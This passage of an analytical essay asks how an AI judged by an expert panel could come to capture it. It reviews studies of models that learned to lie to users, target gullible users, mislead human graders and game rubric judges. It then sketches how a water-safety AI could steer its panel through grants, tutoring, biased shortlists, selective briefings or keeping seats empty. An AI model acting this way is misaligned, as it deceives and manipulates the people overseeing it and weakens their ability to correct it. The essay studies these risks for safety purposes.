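| Booking a trip | Apparent success, because the user could not see that the booking tool had failed | To lie that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
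| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A good experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks, so that the user would go ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been through safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice cases. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training, although the method tried new responses only by random sampling. Training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also made problematic behavior significantly more common.

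These behaviors differ in how closely they resemble changing a panel's standard. In the therapy and political settings, the model found out what users already wanted to hear. When it lied about bookings, it took advantage of what they could not see. The advice setting comes closest, because the model changed what a user did, which changed how the user rated the rest of the conversation. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

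They then made most of the therapy users sensible. Only a small fraction still rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these were just 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did the same in a version whose descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

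The model learned to tell users apart because it was rewarded for pleasing them. It could please all of them only by treating them differently, since encouraging everyone would have displeased 98 users in 100 and encouraging nobody would have failed to please the other two. On standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, it scored the same as before training, so an auditor who looked only at average behavior could easily have passed it.

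### Two countermeasures

One countermeasure, mixing examples of safe behavior into the training, did little to reduce the harm, even when such examples made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

The other countermeasure used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. Williams and colleagues tried basing the vetoes on a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples to avoid. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned instead to make users doubt whether they should travel, which is harder to notice.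 In the therapy and political settings, vetoes removed much of the problematic material, but models still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that got through.

A model trained on users of whom 10 percent were susceptible almost always justified harmful advice in its written reasoning as good for the user's well-being, even where the facts made this hard to do. The reasoning did not expose a simple motive. This suggests that an AI's sincere-sounding account of why it briefed a member of a water panel is weak evidence of what its training rewarded.

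The study's use of simulated users is a serious limitation. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models are more sycophantic than people in real conversations, but that simulated users are more sycophantic than the models. Williams and colleagues argue that only a few real users need to resemble the susceptible simulated ones, because the model can find them. Their 2 percent result supports this argument, but it also comes from simulation.

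### Human graders with little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people grade the outputs of models from before and after RLHF. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question answering each had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Graders earned more for being right, and did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

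Three training runs each used a different reward. For the questions, one run used a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another used a reward model trained on the preferences of users on a public chatbot site. For programming, the third run rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem, a rough imitation of how the students checked programs.

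| Reward | Change in approval | Graders' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The graders did not put in less effort, and the students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. When the trained model argued for a wrong answer to a question, it invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself. Its wrong programs became harder to read and passed the students' tests more often. One program passed all four tests that a student wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test set.

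For comparison, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded true correctness. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell, and graders accepted far fewer additional wrong outputs. On the questions, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and many graders chose "unsure". On programming, graders became more confident and better calibrated. Wen and colleagues conclude that the other models had learned from imperfect rewards to exploit human weaknesses.

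*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review of the code by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, gives another explanation for much of this. It found that the training setup cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models were not given the passages at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could not measure whether its answers were correct.

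Chandna and colleagues repaired the run that used general chat preferences by supplying the full passages, switching to a newer model and making some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, instead of stagnating. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or the other two runs. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short, but did not establish how much this mattered.

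People accepted more wrong outputs after the model was trained, and the original measurements of this still stand. The claim that ordinary RLHF produces the effect is now weaker. The comparison run for the questions does not settle the cause, because true correctness was the only reward that depended on the passage. The programming comparison is more informative, because both of its rewards ran the programs and differed in how thoroughly they tested them.

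In the flawed experiment, the model could seldom find the right answer but could always make an argument sound better. This resembles the earlier condition that influencing the panel has to be easier than cleaning the water. A water panel that reads the AI's reports and never samples the water is in much the same position as those reward models.

### Approval from the public

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The training had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is evidence from real users on a large scale, but it does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data.

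People's approval also affected OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked the update, and the company launched it. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

A model can earn good grades with agreeable answers without any plan to manipulate its graders. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators in Anthropic's training data tended to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. Training on such preferences can favor agreement over truth.

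In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found related effects in newer small models trained on simulated audiences. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, and learned from the versions that most of the audience preferred. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Many of the changes were small in absolute terms. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent under one training method, while in Llama's posts it fell. What Llama learned from simulated customers carried over modestly to real people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

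### Standards from specialists, graders made of software

Medical rubrics come closer to an expert panel because they cover a specialized subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that after Qwen3-4B was trained on medical checklists, its score on checklists of the same kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on clinician-written HealthBench criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for that case.

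The problem came largely from adding up the points, because an answer that misses an urgent referral can make up the lost points with easy advice, such as a reminder to drink water. Requiring answers to satisfy whole groups of items, and adding conditions that voided a group, raised the score on the clinicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. An AI judge applied all of these criteria, so the figures measure how well answers met clinicians' written standards and don't show whether clinicians would be fooled.

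Better judges reduce this kind of exploitation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with a weak judge and a strong one. Three leading models checked the rubric items for which a trained model had just started to earn credit. The share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during medical training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement. Models that compared answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model even to the one trained with the strong judge, because the rubrics had left out qualities such as conciseness.

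A model can also fool a judge more capable than itself. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, given enough training, discovered patterns that exploited stronger judges such as GPT-4.1. Some methods are crude, such as the one in *OPD Before RL* (2026), where a model increasingly wrote that its answer satisfied the rubric when the required explanation was missing. The judge could still award a high score. Scores fell when a judge was told to ignore such claims and quote the text that met each requirement.

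Specialists' feedback can also work as designers intend. *CARF* (2026) compares two versions of a model that screens scientific evidence, only one of which learned from expert feedback. That version excluded 68 percent of the clearly ineligible items that the other had wrongly included, but only 50 percent of the ambiguous ones. If a water panel's feedback works similarly, the AI's remaining errors will be concentrated in borderline cases, where outsiders will also find it hardest to tell whether a lenient verdict is a mistake.

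### From these graders to a standing panel

The experiments make it plausible that an AI trained on a panel's verdicts would learn to influence them without anyone intending it. They also suggest that a filter against one kind of influence may leave the AI with a less visible kind. But most of the trained models were small and far less capable than the leading systems of late 2026. The graders also differed from a panel of toxicologists, in some ways that would probably make the panel easier to influence and others that would make it harder.

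A panel has some advantages over Wen and colleagues' graders, who had minutes for each decision. Its members can take weeks, order their own tests and compare notes. Members who deal with the same AI year after year may also notice that something is wrong, as some of OpenAI's testers did.

The authority's permanence is also a weakness. Williams and colleagues observe that paid graders are harder to exploit than users because a model normally has no information about its grader. A water AI would have the names of the authority's nine members and could learn from their past votes which arguments sway each of them. The model that identified the vulnerable 2 percent of users had only a short background description of each user.

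An AI would find it harder to practice repeatedly on a real panel. Williams and colleagues used about 128,000 opening situations, and no panel of people could issue that many verdicts. Developers would probably train the AI on a simulated panel instead, perhaps a judge built from the members' past ratings. This would protect the members during training, but methods that work on the simulation may also work on them. In Wen and colleagues' study, a model trained to write programs that passed two automatic tests also fooled students who wrote their own tests.

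The largest gap in these experiments is that they show little about influence over time. A simulated user started afresh in every conversation, and a written rubric stayed the same, so the models could only exploit weaknesses that were already there. A toxicologist whom the AI persuades in January still holds the new opinion in December and may pass it on to colleagues. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. None of these experiments tested a campaign lasting years or gave a model any say in who its graders were, who paid them or what rules they followed.

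## Influence over who becomes an expert and who sits on the panel

An AI that answers to a panel for years may be able to influence who its future judges are. It can change the pool of toxicologists that members come from by influencing who gets training, grants and jobs, which may take decades. It can also change who holds the nine seats directly, by influencing whom officials appoint and remove, which can take days. In both cases, the verdicts shift because people with different opinions give them, so no one has to change their mind.

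### How heart drugs passed the wrong test

Cardiologists in the 1970s knew that an irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, often preceded a fatal heart attack. Several drugs suppressed arrhythmias, so they seemed likely to save lives. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how doctors came to prescribe them widely for this reason.

Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could make some arrhythmias worse and that most patients needed no treatment. Researchers around him treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by how many of those patients died, which takes years to find out. The researchers Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead judged a drug by how well it suppressed arrhythmias, which takes days or weeks and costs far less.

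Drug companies funded researchers who used the quick measure. When the companies organized a conference on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate these drugs, they arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that counting deaths would be unreasonably expensive. Researchers who disagreed attended, but none of them gave a talk on how to measure whether the drugs worked. Over the next few years the quick measure became the default, even for researchers without industry money. When Winkle later found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began to test them more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. Researchers who kept their favorable views of the drugs published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels.

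In 1989 a large randomized trial that counted deaths found that the drugs increased them. Holman and Bruner cite one estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, if not hundreds of thousands.

Morganroth had held the same views before he worked with industry, and many industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner call what the companies did *industrial selection*, which means biasing a field by funding researchers who already use favorable methods, without needing to corrupt anyone. The history can't show that selection was enough to mislead cardiology, because the researchers had conflicts of interest that may also have affected their judgment. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation in which money cannot affect anyone's judgment.

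### A simulated field of twenty researchers

The simulation adapts an earlier one by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Twenty researchers compare leaving patients untreated, which succeeds half the time, with giving them a drug, which succeeds 45 percent of the time. Each round works as follows:

1. Each researcher chooses the option that he or she currently believes is better and tries it on a number of patients. This number, the researcher's productivity, starts between 50 and 100 and differs from person to person.
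2. The researcher's method affects how many successes he or she records. The simulation draws each person's success rate for the drug from a bell curve centered on 0.45, and the rate for no treatment from one centered on 0.5. The spread of these curves represents how much methods differ.
3. Researchers update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
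4. With a probability of 2 percent, one researcher leaves. The newcomer who fills the place copies the method of somebody already in the field. The chance of copying a particular person equals that person's share of the field's total productivity, so someone who runs twice as many trials is twice as likely to pass on a method.
5. A company pays for extra trials by every researcher whose success rate for the drug exceeds a cut-off. In the main simulations the cut-off is 0.48.

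A small calculation shows how funding affects whom newcomers copy. If the bell curves have a standard deviation of 0.05, about 27 percent of researchers pass the cut-off, or roughly five in twenty. Suppose everyone runs 75 trials and funding adds 100. When one of the fifteen unfunded researchers leaves, the five funded ones account for 875 of the remaining 1,925 trials. The newcomer then has a 45 percent chance of copying one of those five, compared with 26 percent if nobody had funding. A newcomer who copies one of them passes the same cut-off and gets funding too, which makes the next newcomer still more likely to learn a method that favors the drug. The funded researchers' results also make up a larger share of the evidence that everyone else reads.

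Holman and Bruner ran the simulation without industry funding and with funding that gave each recipient 20 or 100 extra trials. The more the company paid, the less often the field settled on the better option, and even small amounts made a significant difference. Even without funding, greater diversity of method led to more errors, because some methods happened to make the drug look better. When everyone used the same method, the company had no effect, because nobody passed its cut-off.

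This last result is a weak argument for making everyone use the same method, because the simulation assumes that the shared method is accurate: a field without diversity measures both options at their true success rates. A real field could agree on a bad method. For example, if every cardiologist had counted suppressed arrhythmias, no company would have needed to select particular cardiologists.

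Public funding can make a field more or less reliable, depending on how the funder chooses whom to support. Holman and Bruner added to their model an agency that supports anyone who runs more than 75 trials per round. A researcher who runs 60 trials and gets funding for 20 more from the company qualifies for public money as well, while an equally productive colleague with a less favorable method does not. This merit-based policy made the field less reliable. When the agency ignored trials that industry had paid for, its funding made the field significantly more reliable.

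The simulated researchers are more gullible than real ones. They accept each other's figures without asking how anyone measured success, and none of them can run the equivalent of the 1989 trial. The simulation shows that selection alone can mislead a field of honest people, but not how much of the damage in cardiology came from selection.

### A funder that has to learn whom to fund

In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no real funder knows this, and suspected that the company's foreknowledge produced the result. They replaced the company with a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which choices earn it reward.

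In their simulation, 100 scientists test a hypothesis that is true but bad for a company's business. Their studies support the hypothesis 55 percent of the time on average, though the rate varies among scientists because their methods differ. In each of 400 rounds, the program decides whether to fund each scientist. If a funded study favors the company, the program becomes more likely to fund that scientist again. It gets no information about scientists it hasn't funded, so it makes half its choices at random to keep finding new candidates. All the scientists then update their beliefs based on the results of the funded studies.

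The program did not need the advance knowledge. When it was the only funder, the scientists soon moved away from the truth, and if their methods varied enough, it could lead them to agree on the opposite conclusion. A second funder that chose scientists at random weakened the effect, so the company could mislead the field only when methods varied more widely. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest exploring research lotteries, which choose at random among proposals that pass a quality check.

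The scientists in this simulation never change their methods, and no teachers pass methods on to students. The program misleads the scientists only by changing how many studies of each kind exist. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, funding affects both the evidence and the training of newcomers.

Some of the assumptions favor the program. It has no budget limit and can fund all 100 scientists in the same round. Its learning rate is also 1.05, above the usual maximum of 1, so each new result more than replaces what it had learned. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto report that this setting seems to affect only how quickly the program settles on a policy, but they have not explored it thoroughly.

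Reviews of clinical research have found that industry-sponsored studies are significantly more likely than independent ones to favor the sponsor, although standard checks rate their methods at least as highly. Companies could produce this pattern by selecting honest researchers whose methods tend to give favorable results. They could also produce it by comparing their drugs with poorly chosen alternatives or leaving bad results unpublished, so the reviews can't establish how common this kind of selection is.

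### Grants, tutoring and research assistance from an AI

The funder in the second simulation is a simple AI. It pursues results that favor the company without telling anyone anything false, and the scientists it funds report their findings honestly. An AI with a verdict-tracking goal could do the same if it controlled a research budget.

Toxicologists might disagree about how to detect kidney damage from a solvent, with some looking for a marker in the blood after three weeks and others following patients for ten years. The blood test might miss damage that develops slowly, without anyone knowing this yet. If the water AI makes many grants and renews those whose results led to certificates, it will pay mostly for blood tests. This can happen even if its letters to applicants are truthful and every project it funds is competent.

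An AI tutor would affect how newcomers learn their methods. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, no human teacher can train more than a fraction of the field, but one AI system could tutor most of the toxicology students in a country. If its worked examples all use the blood test, most of the next generation may begin with that method. The field would also be less diverse, with fewer people who might notice what the blood test misses.

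An AI research assistant would have an effect similar to that of the company's extra trials. Software can speed up the analysis of blood samples but can't shorten a ten-year study, so researchers who use the quicker method would benefit more. They would publish more, train more students and win more grants from agencies that reward output.

The research assistant can have this effect without any interest in certificates. It would give the same help if the blood tests kept showing damage and plants lost their certificates, so its help is not capture under the two-part test for telling capture from honest information. The panel's verdicts could still become less accurate about the state of the water. The water AI's grants would be capture, because it would have stopped renewing them if they had led to it losing certificates.

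These are inferences from small simulations, neither of which included a tutor or an assistant. If they are right, many of the usual safeguards for research funding would miss the problem. Holman and Bruner discuss guidelines that protect whistle-blowers, guarantee researchers the freedom to publish and call for independent oversight. They think even perfect compliance would not prevent industrial selection, because there is no misconduct to report. A more useful check on the water AI would be to track the share of the field's research that uses each method, and how it changes once the AI starts awarding grants.

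A change in who becomes an expert eventually changes who sits on the panel, even if officials fill the seats impartially. Suppose 30 percent of toxicologists rely on the blood test and officials draw nine members by lot. Those who rely on the test have about a 10 percent chance of holding a majority. If their share of the field rises to 60 percent, that chance rises to about 73 percent.

Changing who the experts are takes a long time, so an AI would gain from it only if it plans far ahead. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, one researcher leaves every 50 rounds on average, so replacing twenty takes about 1,000 rounds. Grants for studies can influence the experts sooner, because the current members read the studies as they appear.

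### Jobs after the panel

Some panel members will later want to work for the organizations they have been judging. The *revolving door* is the movement of people between regulators and the firms they regulate. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, so it probably didn't depend on explicit deals. Later patents cited these patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality.

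The prospect of a private-sector job can also make officials stricter. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The evidence mostly supported the idea that lawyers enforce the rules more aggressively when they hope to move to private practice, because employers see a tough record as a sign of skill. There were also some signs of leniency in part of the sample.

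The effect on a water panel would therefore depend on how members' records on the panel affect their chances of a job afterwards. If the AI's plants hire former members as consultants but rarely make offers to those who raised objections, current members can work out that objecting may hurt their careers, even if no one promises them anything. The operator could weaken this effect by taking hiring decisions away from the AI, or by barring members from such jobs for some years after they leave the panel, though a long ban might also discourage good toxicologists from serving.

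### The American vaccine committee

Appointing and removing members can change a panel much faster than any of this, as a recent American case shows, though it didn't involve AI.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the US government on vaccines since 1964. Its members review evidence and vote in public. The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, then decides whether to adopt each recommendation. These decisions have consequences under several laws. For example, insurers have to cover recommended vaccines at no cost to the patient, and a federal program buys vaccines for children from a list the committee sets.

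On June 9, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. Two days later he announced the first replacements. The table lists the main events that followed, most of them as reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The new members recommended against flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal. They also reaffirmed annual flu vaccination and recommended a new product that protects infants from RSV, a respiratory virus. |
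| September 2025 | They replaced the general recommendation of COVID-19 vaccines with individual decisions between patients and clinicians, and recommended against a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. |
| December 2025 | They voted 8 to 3 to make hepatitis B vaccination an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. |
| January 2026 | Without consulting the committee, the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from seventeen to eleven. |
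| March 2026 | A federal judge suspended 13 of the 15 appointments then in force, the new members' votes and the January schedule. |
| May 2026 | The CDC published notice of a revised charter that widened the range of expertise members may have. |
| October 2026 | An appeals court heard the government's case for restoring the appointments. |

Kennedy justified the removals by accusing the old committee of serving industry. In a *Wall Street Journal* article published the day he announced them, he wrote that persistent conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become little more than a rubber stamp for vaccines. He later removed representatives of medical societies from its working groups on the grounds that they belonged to special interest groups.

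The evidence on financial ties does not fit the charge well. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict of interest had fallen from 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. The low figure is not evidence of industrial selection, though it cannot rule it out, because members chosen that way would have nothing to declare.

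Medical societies including the American College of Physicians and the Infectious Diseases Society of America argued in the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Plaintiffs' Response Brief* (2026) that the new committee members lacked the qualifications for the job. They also argued that the committee was unbalanced because most members shared Kennedy's hostility to vaccines. The government replied that all the members held advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds.

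### What the judge compared

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced in its points of view and suited to its functions. In an order included as an exhibit to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026), Judge Brian Murphy compared the new members with the committee's charter. The charter called for people who know immunization practice, use vaccines in clinical work, or have expertise in researching or assessing vaccines.

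Murphy found that at most six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines, though he accepted that many were experts in their own fields. The six included two whom Kennedy had appointed after the societies filed their motion, and whom Murphy assumed to be qualified. Six others, among them a psychiatrist and a transplant surgeon, appeared to have no vaccine expertise. He found that the remaining three, including a professor of operations management who had co-written two recent papers on COVID-19 vaccines, had too little. Murphy acknowledged that more evidence about the members' experience might exist, since the government had relied on the short biographies on the committee's website.

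Murphy also looked at how Kennedy had chosen the new committee's members. Filling seats had traditionally taken about two years, with a public call for candidates and a detailed review by a steering committee. Kennedy made his first appointments less than four months after taking office. Murphy concluded that the societies were likely to win their claim that the new committee broke the law. He did not rule on their separate claim of undue influence, and he did not have to decide whether the old committee had served industry.

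The order also left the committee without enough members to vote. BioWorld's *Judge pauses Kennedy's changes to ACIP vaccine schedules* quotes Murphy asking, "how can a committee meet without nearly the entirety of its membership?" The suspension covered votes that expanded protection as well as votes that reduced it. The Congressional Research Service notes that it is now unclear whether a recommendation for the new RSV product still stands, which could affect whether insurers have to pay for it.

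The government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. Its lawyers argued that an appointment harms nobody by itself, because a recommendation has no legal effect until the CDC director adopts it. They also objected that the judge had examined the members' credentials himself and had suspended some members he never found unqualified. He had found nine of the thirteen unqualified, but suspended them all because he concluded that a flawed appointment process had tainted the whole committee.

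*US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that some of the three appeals judges had doubts about the order at the October 6 hearing. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why the law authorized blocking the appointees. A lawyer for the medical societies replied that the block protected public health. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026. The health department is accepting nominations for new members until December 31, according to *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026), which comes from one of the plaintiffs.

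### Rules that name an office

If a rule gives authority to an office, that authority passes to whoever holds the office. The laws on vaccine coverage refer to the committee without naming its members. When Kennedy replaced the 17 people who had sat on it in early 2025, their successors gained the votes that could change what insurers had to pay for, although Congress had not changed the laws. Some states have since rewritten laws that cited the committee. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to track the panel's verdicts defers to whoever sits on the panel.

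The American rules also require the CDC director to adopt each recommendation. But the CDC is part of the department that Kennedy runs, and it adopted all three votes that the medical societies challenged. A second approval is much more useful if the person who appoints the panel has no power over the person who approves its recommendations.

Naming the committee in law did protect it from being bypassed. Murphy held that the CDC had no authority to issue the January schedule on its own, because Congress had tied the schedule to ACIP's recommendations. Similarly, an AI whose goal counts only the panel's certificates gets no points for anyone else's approval. This protects the panel's role but also makes its seats more valuable to the AI.

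An AI can also benefit from empty seats. As long as ACIP cannot vote, the suspended changes stay suspended and most of the older recommendations remain in force. If the water panel's certificates stayed valid until the panel withdrew them, an AI with 95 certified plants could benefit from keeping the panel short of a quorum, for instance by finding accurate but minor objections to each nominee. If certificates expired after a year, the AI would lose that benefit because it would need a working panel to renew them.

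ACIP's charter gave the judge a written standard to compare the members against, and the designers of the water system could write a similar one. They would have to prevent whoever makes the appointments from changing it, since the government widened ACIP's requirements two months after losing in court. They would also need to check for more than expertise. Suppose an official has to fill one seat on the water panel, and 30 toxicologists meet every written requirement, ten of whom rely on the blood test. The AI draws up a shortlist of five from those ten, with an accurate résumé for each. The official is free to choose any of the five, but will still appoint someone who relies on the blood test.

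Each of the five résumés would look fine, but an auditor who compared the shortlist with all 30 candidates could notice that all five names came from the ten blood-test researchers. If the AI had chosen without regard to method, that would happen less than once in 500 attempts. The comparison is harder to interpret if the AI has funded blood-test research for years, because those ten may then have the longest publication lists, and ranking candidates by publications would also favor them.

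## Influence over what the experts know

An AI can also shift a panel's verdicts without replacing any members or telling them anything false. Even if the nine toxicologists are honest and competent, and revise their opinions exactly as the evidence requires, their verdicts depend on which evidence reaches them. An AI that runs the plants and writes the reports has a lot of control over which evidence does.

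### The tobacco companies' pamphlet

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, which then had the world's largest circulation, published an article on the evidence that cigarettes cause cancer. A year later the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to respond with their own research. In 1954 their new research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. It emphasized independent research that suited the industry and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner 2018) calls this *selective sharing*, which means passing on only the true findings that favor one conclusion.

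The history can't show how much the pamphlet mattered. Smoking was common even among doctors and legislators, and the industry gave politicians a lot of money. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a simulation in which sharing results is the only thing a propagandist can do:

1. Scientists compare two treatments. Treatment A works half the time, and everyone knows this. Treatment B works slightly more often, for example 55 percent of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 55 or 45 percent.
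2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. As in Holman and Bruner's simulation, scientists then try the treatment they favor and update by Bayes's rule, so those who favor A produce no new evidence about B.
3. Policymakers run no experiments. They start out doubting B, hear from some of the scientists, and update by the same rule.
4. The propagandist sees all the scientists' results and sends the policymakers every one that makes B look worse than A. The propagandist invents nothing and does not try to influence the scientists.

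In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99 percent confident that B was better, while the policymakers became nearly certain that A was. Without the propagandist, the policymakers were usually right.

Suppose twenty scientists each try B on ten patients. By Bayes's rule, each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 55/45 and each failure divides them by the same amount, so only the number of successes minus failures matters. The average result is 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a difference of +1. But by chance, about 26 percent of results will have more failures than successes, which gives the propagandist about five to share each round. These average 3.5 successes and 6.5 failures, so together they add up to about −16. A policymaker who also hears directly from ten scientists gets only +10 from them on average. If the policymaker initially gave B a 25 percent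 chance of being better, five average rounds would reduce that to about 0.1 percent. Hearing from sixteen of the twenty scientists would roughly cancel the propagandist's effect.

### What makes the policymakers harder to mislead

Listening to more scientists helped policymakers in all of the simulations. A bigger difference between the treatments and larger studies also helped, because fewer results then favored the worse treatment. If each scientist in the example treated 100 patients instead of ten, about 13 percent of results would favor A, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand would. For a fixed research budget, a few large studies therefore protect policymakers better than many small ones.

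More research doesn't always help policymakers reach the truth. If the field grows but each policymaker still listens to the same number of scientists, the propagandist has more misleading results to share. Scientists who take longer to agree are often more likely to reach the truth, but if the propagandist is more influential than the scientists, policymakers' beliefs become less accurate during the delay.

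These policymakers are rational in a limited sense, because they interpret each result correctly but never ask why they received it. A policymaker who knew the propagandist's rule, and that there were twenty scientists, could infer from five unfavorable results that the other fifteen were not unfavorable. The policymakers also count a result twice if it comes from both a scientist and the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues found that removing the double counting weakened the propagandist, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists, but left the overall pattern similar. They think policymakers might learn to adjust for filtered evidence, but warn that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

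### Sharing other people's studies or running one's own

The tobacco industry also paid for studies and published only those that suited it. In a second version of the simulation, the propagandist runs honest experiments and hides the unwelcome results. This works best when each study is as small as possible. If treatment B works 55 percent of the time, one study of 1,000 patients will almost certainly show that B is better. If the propagandist instead runs 1,000 studies of one patient each, B will fail in about 450 of them, and publishing only those makes it look as if B never works.

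Sharing other people's results is often a better strategy for a propagandist than running studies. It costs little, and critics can't use the source of funding to dismiss the results. It works best when the field is large and its studies are small, because the scientists then produce many misleading results on their own. Industrial selection can increase the number of these results. By contrast, a propagandist who runs the studies becomes less effective as the number of independent scientists grows.

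A water AI could share evidence selectively just by choosing which papers to attach to a weekly briefing. Telling the AI to be balanced would not fully solve this. Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved toward the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had shared everything, and never faster than if the journalist had picked two results at random. If twenty studies find that a solvent damages kidneys and two do not, a briefing that describes one of each makes the question look much more open than it is.

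### A judge who knows what the prosecutor is doing

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that whoever chooses what to investigate can influence a panel, even if the panel knows what they want and sees every result. An AI that makes this choice could therefore influence the panel without hiding anything from it.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both believe there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report everything he finds. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 percent of the time if the investigation is perfect.

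The prosecutor's best option is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. Among 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the defendants it points to are therefore guilty, which makes convicting and acquitting them equally good for the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts in a tie. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

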